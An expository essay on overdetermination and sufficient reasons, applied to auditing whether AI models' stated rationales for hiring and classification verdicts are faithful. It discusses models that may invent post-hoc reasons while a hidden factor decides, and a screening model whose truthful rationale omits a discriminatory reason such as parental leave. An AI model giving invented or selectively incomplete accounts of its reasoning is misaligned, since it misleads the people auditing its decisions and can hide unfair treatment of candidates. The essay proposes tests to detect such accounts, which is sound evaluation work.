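A model's rationales can also vary when every run decides on the same grounds. Suppose an application has three shortcomings, each sufficient for rejection. A model that cites a different one in each run gives a true reason every time. Philosophers call the presence of several sufficient causes overdetermination, and the most natural test of whether one thing caused another fails in these cases.

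### Causes that make no difference on their own

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) says that event B depends causally on event A if B would not have occurred without A, and that A counts as a cause of B if a chain of such dependences leads from A to B. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that lawyers use the same idea of dependence in the "but-for" test.

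Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives a case that the but-for test can't handle. Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Either dose alone would have killed him, so by the test neither woman caused his death. Lewis's chains don't help, because the death doesn't depend on any effect that only one dose had. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepted that the simplest analysis of this kind "breaks down in cases of redundant causation".

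Philosophers distinguish overdetermination from preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it otherwise. In an example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's aim is also perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Most people would still call Suzy's throw, not Billy's, the cause.

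Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed repairing the but-for test by modeling a situation with variables and equations, then adjusting part of the model before applying the test. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match. If nobody had dropped the match, the forest would have burned with the lightning and survived without it. The lightning therefore counts as a cause, and by the same argument so does the match.

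Halpern later tightened the rule so that the test may hold other variables at their actual values but may not give them new ones. It can therefore no longer remove the match when testing whether the lightning alone was a cause. Removing either event alone doesn't prevent the fire, but removing both does, so the cause is the pair and each event is "part of a cause". *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) assigns each event a responsibility of 1/2 because both have to change to prevent the fire. If the fire had required both events, each would be a cause by itself, with a responsibility of 1.

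A problem with the repair is that what counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives are considered. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. Dyrkolbotn shows that under Halpern's newer definition, Jane is not even part of a cause if Julie could have given nothing. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of a cause, although both women acted exactly as before. Similarly, in a hiring audit, whether the leadership record counts as a cause of a rejection may depend on which altered versions of the application the auditor considers.

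### Sufficient reasons

Logic lets us describe such verdicts without deciding which reason was the cause. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) treats a classifier as a function that turns yes-or-no facts about a case into a yes-or-no decision. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were dropped from it.

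In their example, a college admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and also meet at least one further condition: they have applied before, have good grades, or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. The college's decision to admit him has two sufficient reasons:

- He passed the exam and has applied before.
- He passed the exam and has work experience.

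Passing the exam appears in both of Greg's sufficient reasons, so it is necessary, meaning he would lose his place without it. The complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience.

Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason. Susan, a first-time applicant with no work experience, is admitted because she passed the exam and has good grades. Greg's admission has more than one sufficient reason, so they don't use "because" for it. Everyday rationales don't follow this convention, so "admitted because he passed the exam and has work experience" could mean either that these facts were enough or that he needed both.

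A claim that a reason is sufficient can be tested, because any two applicants who share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. If passing the exam and having work experience was enough to admit Greg, it is enough to admit anyone. But applicants can get the same decision without sharing a sufficient reason, as Greg and Susan do when both are admitted.

A verdict can have a very large number of sufficient reasons. If a rule requires any ten of twenty criteria and a candidate meets them all, there are 184,756 sufficient reasons, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) therefore recommends working with the complete reason instead of a list. Darwiche and Hirth can compute it efficiently when the classifier is represented as a suitable logical circuit, but nobody has a language model in that form.

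### Meeting two criteria out of four

Suppose a company screens applications with a fixed rule. It advances anyone who meets at least two of four criteria: five years in logistics, experience of leading a team, responsibility for a budget, and a degree. One candidate meets all four. Any two criteria are enough and no single one is, so this verdict has six sufficient reasons, one for each pair:

- logistics and leadership
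- logistics and budget
- logistics and degree
- leadership and budget
- leadership and degree
- budget and degree

After each decision, a reporting program picks one of the six pairs at random and prints it as the reason. One run prints "leadership and a degree", and the next may print "logistics and budget responsibility". Each reason is true, because the candidate meets both criteria and meeting both guarantees the verdict.

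The reports are also inconsistent. Two of them name the same pair with probability 1/6. The overlap measure from the medical study (shared items divided by distinct items, also called the Jaccard overlap) captures partial agreement. Whichever pair the first report names, the second has one way to match it exactly (an overlap of 1), four ways to share one criterion (1/3) and one way to share none (0). The mean overlap is

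(1 × 1 + 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 7/18 ≈ 0.39

The chance that ten reports would all name the same pair of reasons is about one in ten million. A recruiter who treats variation between reports as a sign that the reasons are invented would dismiss a program that never prints a false reason.

Overlap falls further as criteria are added. If any two of eight criteria are enough and the candidate meets all eight, there are 28 sufficient pairs and the mean overlap is 0.18. With twelve criteria it is 0.12, close to the highest average overlap of cited concepts that Bolla and colleagues found in their medical study. The low overlap in that study doesn't establish whether the models had many sufficient reasons or invented the ones they gave.

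A different program could print "leadership and a degree" every time. Its reports would be just as truthful and much more consistent, but less useful, because ten of them would reveal only one of the six pairs, while ten random reports reveal about five on average.

Editing the application gives the following results for a report that cites leadership and a degree.

| Edit to the application | Criteria still met | Verdict |
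|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Advance |
| Remove the degree | 3 | Advance |
| Remove leadership and the degree | 2 | Advance |
| Remove leadership, the degree and budget responsibility | 1 | Reject |
| Keep only leadership and the degree | 2 | Advance |
| Keep only the degree | 1 | Reject |

A removal test would suggest that the cited pair did not affect the verdict, since the candidate advances without it. The opposite test, which keeps only the cited pair, shows that it was enough for the candidate to advance.

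Halpern's newer definition gives a third answer. The verdict changes only if the candidate loses three of the four criteria, so any three form a joint cause, and each criterion has a responsibility of 1/3. A truthful rationale names two facts, one fewer than must be removed to change the verdict.

### Why removal tests miss redundant causes

A removal test applies the but-for test to a model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on the internals of neural networks has the same weakness, because researchers usually switch off one component at a time and measure how much the output changes.

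Suppose two neurons each add 6 to a model's log-odds of "reject", which would otherwise be −3. With both neurons active, the log-odds are 9 and the probability of "reject" is 0.9999. Switching off either neuron lowers the log-odds to 3 and the probability to 0.95. Switching off both lowers the probability to 0.05. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time and ignores small effects would conclude that neither matters, although together they decide the verdict.

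Preemption also occurs inside networks. Researchers have found "backup heads", components that take over when the main ones are switched off. Mueller expects simple removal to find the main component and miss the backup. This holds only if the backup compensates for just part of the loss. If it compensated fully, the output would stay the same and removal would miss both.

Testing every combination would solve the problem in principle but quickly becomes impractical. An application with 20 relevant facts has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million possible sets. Mueller suggests searching greedily, adding one component at a time to the set under test, and also activating components that are normally inactive. A component that produces the behavior when activated can be a cause even if removing it does nothing.

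*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) shows how much this second kind of test can add. In its example, a tiny network copies a yes-or-no input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either is on. Researchers often check an explanation by keeping the pathway it describes and switching off everything else. Here, "the network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" all pass this check perfectly.

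Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable. Given this evidence, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices instead of picking one. A rationale for a verdict with several sufficient reasons could do the same: "Either the candidate's leadership record or their employment gap would have been enough."

Another intervention does settle it. The researcher gives the network the input "no" and switches on A by hand. The network outputs "yes", which it would not do if it used only B. Switching on B in the same way rules out the explanation that the network uses only A, leaving only the explanation that it uses both. The example is easy because its designers knew which interventions would distinguish the explanations. Finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem, according to the paper.

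### How common redundancy is

Redundancy is common inside neural networks. Mueller cites studies that found it in trained language models, even for abstract tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Developers can also delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This would be hard if every part were essential.

Overdetermination is not necessarily equally common. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had shown that it was possible and had found cases of preemption. When several components support one output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, however, treats the prevalence of overdetermined structures as a central problem for the field, citing,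 among other evidence, exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behavior.

These findings are about a model's internal components, while a rationale usually cites facts about a case. A job candidate who lacks the required experience, degree and work permit gives any sensible screener three reasons for rejection, each sufficient alone, however the screener works internally. Verdicts with several sufficient reasons are probably common in easy cases, but the studies of internal components don't show how common.

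### A bound that sets a maximum

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative and solving math problems. They deleted one sentence at a time from each chain of thought and recorded how often the answer changed. To try to rule out redundancy as an explanation for the results, they also supplied each sentence alone and recorded how often the model gave its original answer.

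| Model and task | Answer changed without one sentence | Answer stayed with only one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, reviews | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, math | 1.4% | 90.9% |

They call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative", meaning that the model writes it but doesn't use it. A critic could reply that GPT-5.4 wrote several good arguments and needed only one. To answer this, they suppose that a chain of thought contains k independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer. Deleting a sentence damages at most one line, or 1/k of the total, so the share of deletions that change the answer is at most 1/k:

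share ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/share

GPT-5.4's share is 0.001, so k is at most 1,000. Basu and Chakraborty reverse this bound and conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 lines of reasoning to classify a review. They therefore reject redundancy as absurd.

If a rationale contains two lines of reasoning that each lead to the answer, deleting a sentence may break one but leaves the other, so no single deletion would change the answer. The rare changes in GPT-5.4's answers could then be noise. The bound therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that has a second sufficient argument.

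GPT-5.4 may still ignore its reasoning. Some other models in the study classified reviews about equally well without writing any reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was one percentage point more accurate without it. But a model can ignore its written reasoning and still name the right fact there. One review contained the phrase "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4's first step cited the word "slow". The model may have used that word directly from the review, in which case the step is unnecessary for the answer but still gives the actual reason for it. Deleting "slow" from the review would test this, but deleting the reasoning step would not.

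In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with one clear cue or with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning seemed decorative, deleting a sentence changed 3% to 18% of answers for single-cue reviews and 28% to 35% for conflicting ones. They infer that conflicting cues make models reason. Redundancy would produce the same pattern if several sentences in a one-sided review each pointed to the answer, while a mixed review required the model to weigh every sentence.

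The results at the other end of the table also need checking. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. With only one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. This suggests that the shortened reasoning often stopped the model from giving a usable answer, and some of the 88.3% may have the same cause. Kimi's results have a similar problem. It seems to need its reasoning as a whole but no particular sentence, as it would if its answers were overdetermined. But the evidence that it needs any reasoning is its 0% score when told to answer directly, and it scored 0% even on the two-way review task.

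### Four explanations and four tests

Suppose that a model reaches the same verdict in most runs, and the recruiter wants to know how the cited reasons relate to it. There are four possibilities:

- The verdict has several sufficient reasons, and each rationale cites one of them.
- Different runs decide on different grounds, and each rationale reports the grounds of its own run.
- The model invents its reasons, and they vary. A factor that no rationale mentions produces the verdict.
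- The model invents one reason and repeats it. Again, an unmentioned factor produces the verdict.

The table shows the expected results of four tests, assuming the edits work as intended and the recruiter runs each version many times. A "mid-run edit" replaces the passage of reasoning that introduces the cited reason and lets the model continue from there.

| Explanation | Remove one cited reason | Remove all cited reasons together | Keep only one cited reason | Mid-run edit |
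|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sufficient reasons | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Different grounds in different runs | Verdict becomes somewhat rarer | Verdict becomes much rarer | Verdict stays common | Verdict depends on the new passage |
| Varying invention | Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |
| One repeated invention | Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |

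Removing one cited reason, the most common test in the literature, gives the same result in three of the four rows, so it can't distinguish a truthful rationale for an overdetermined verdict from a wholly invented one. Removing all the cited reasons together can distinguish them, and so can keeping only one.

The earlier example, in which the model's reasoning took one of three directions, fits the row for different grounds. Removing the gap lowered the rejection rate only from 70% to 63%. Removing the leadership record as well would leave only the reasoning about logistics and lower the rate to 10%. Replacing a passage about leadership with one about logistics would lower the chance of rejection in that run from 90% to 10%. If leadership and the gap were both sufficient in every run, the model would still reject the candidate over whichever one remained.

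Detecting small effects requires many runs. The recruiter would need about 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 63% at the usual 5% significance level. With only ten runs of each, the recruiter would usually detect no effect and might wrongly conclude that the gap was irrelevant.

The two invention rows are identical, so these tests can't separate them. The recruiter can tell them apart by reading the rationales, because only one set varies.

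### What the tests need and when they fail

An edit that removes a reason must leave a normal application. Deleting the dates around an employment gap hides the gap, but the model may then reject the résumé because dates are missing. The verdict stays the same for a new reason, which makes the gap look irrelevant. Filling the two-year gap with an ordinary job is safer, though it also adds experience.

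Removing all the cited reasons together is a reliable test only if the list of reasons is complete, and a model that always cites the same reason can leave it incomplete. Suppose a candidate's leadership record and employment gap are each sufficient for rejection, but the model always cites leadership. Removing the leadership record alone doesn't change the verdict, so the cited reason looks invented every time. If the model cited leadership in some runs and the gap in others, the recruiter would have both reasons to remove. Variation can therefore make truthful rationales easier to verify.

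The same problem arises if a factor nobody suspects, such as the candidate's postcode, is also sufficient for the verdict. The verdict then stays the same when every cited reason is removed, but this doesn't show that the cited reasons had no influence on it.

Joint removal inside a model has this weakness too. When Wang and colleagues deleted the features that a direct answer shared with the chain of thought, they took a large drop in the answer's probability as evidence of faithfulness and a drop near zero as a possible sign of post-hoc rationalization. A near-zero drop could also mean that features outside the deleted set were enough for the answer. They partly checked for this by also deleting an equal number of the direct answer's other active features, which added almost nothing to the average drop. But we can infer little from a large average about the individual answers where the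 drop was close to zero.

Removing two reasons at once can even hide that each was essential. Suppose a company advances licensed applicants to senior posts if they have both a management degree and management experience, and to trainee posts if they have neither. A licensed applicant with both would be rejected if they lacked only the degree or only the experience, but would still advance if they lacked both. Darwiche and Hirth use a formula of this form to show that a decision can survive such a change for a different reason.

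**Keeping only the cited reason** produces the strangest inputs. Any sensible model would reject an application that contains only "led a team of four for one year", so the test provides little evidence about rejections. The recruiter can instead follow Mueller's advice to activate a possible cause where it is normally absent. They can take several strong applications that the model advances and cut each candidate's leadership experience to one year. If the model then rejects them all, limited leadership is probably sufficient. If it rejects only some, limited leadership is sufficient only in combination with other facts. A single counterexample refutes the claim that it is always sufficient, provided the recruiter has ruled out a random change.

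**Editing the reasoning mid-run** requires a model that writes its reasoning before the verdict and lets the recruiter continue from an altered version. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions often had almost no effect, so it is better to resample until the model writes a different passage. The test can also make an invented rationale look like real reasoning if a hidden factor steers what the model writes, as the names did for Demir and Clark.

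The tests are more informative together. If the verdict stays the same when all the cited reasons are removed, and also when only those reasons remain, then the cited reasons were sufficient, but so was something else.

### True rationales that omit a discriminatory reason

A partial rationale gives one sufficient reason and omits another. Often this is harmless, as when a job candidate who lacks both a required license and the minimum experience is told only about the license. The omission matters when the company must not use the omitted reason.

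Suppose the screening model rejects anyone with less than three years of leadership experience, and also rejects anyone whose résumé shows a career break for parental leave. A candidate has one year of leadership experience and has taken parental leave. In all ten runs, the model gives "limited leadership experience" as the reason. The rationale is consistent, plausible and true. Whenever the recruiter tests an application with limited leadership experience, the model rejects it.

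An audit of this one rejection would find no discrimination. Removing the parental leave leaves the verdict unchanged, so by the but-for test the leave wasn't a cause. But if the candidate spends two more years leading a team and applies again, the model may reject the new application because of the leave.

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected facts, such as gender or ethnicity, would change it, and a classifier biased if any of its decisions is. In their example, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. One applicant, Lisa, has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The decision to admit her is unbiased, because her grades and exam result would have been enough wherever she came from.

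However, the applicant's grades and hometown would also have been enough for the same verdict, and this second sufficient reason proves that the classifier is biased. For example, Nancy and Heather both have good grades and failed the exam, and they differ only in their hometowns. The college admits Heather, who comes from a rich hometown, and rejects Nancy.

They prove two general rules:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected fact.
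- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected fact.

Under the first rule, a rationale that cites only Lisa's grades and exam result is enough, if true, to show that her own admission was fair, but under the second it leaves out the evidence that the college treats other applicants unfairly.

A biased decision can pass an audit that changes one protected fact at a time. Bob, a man from a rich hometown, is admitted with good grades despite failing the exam. If he were a woman, his hometown would still get him in, and if he came from a poorer town, being male would. His admission depended on these two facts, but an auditor would see that only by changing both at once.

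A partial rationale can leave out the protected fact, and how often it does depends on how the model chooses which reason to cite. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* describes an applicant, Robin, who has five sufficient reasons for admission, three of which include a rich hometown. If a model picked one at random in each run, the chance that all ten of ten runs would omit the hometown is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. A model that tends to cite conventional reasons might omit it every time. Asking the model to list every sufficient reason may reveal the others, but the model generates that list in the same way as any other rationale, so the recruiter has to test it too.

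Testing for an omitted reason requires cases where the stated reason doesn't apply. In the parental-leave example, the recruiter would raise the candidate's leadership experience to eight years, so that a lack of experience could no longer explain a rejection, and then compare the model's verdicts with and without the leave.
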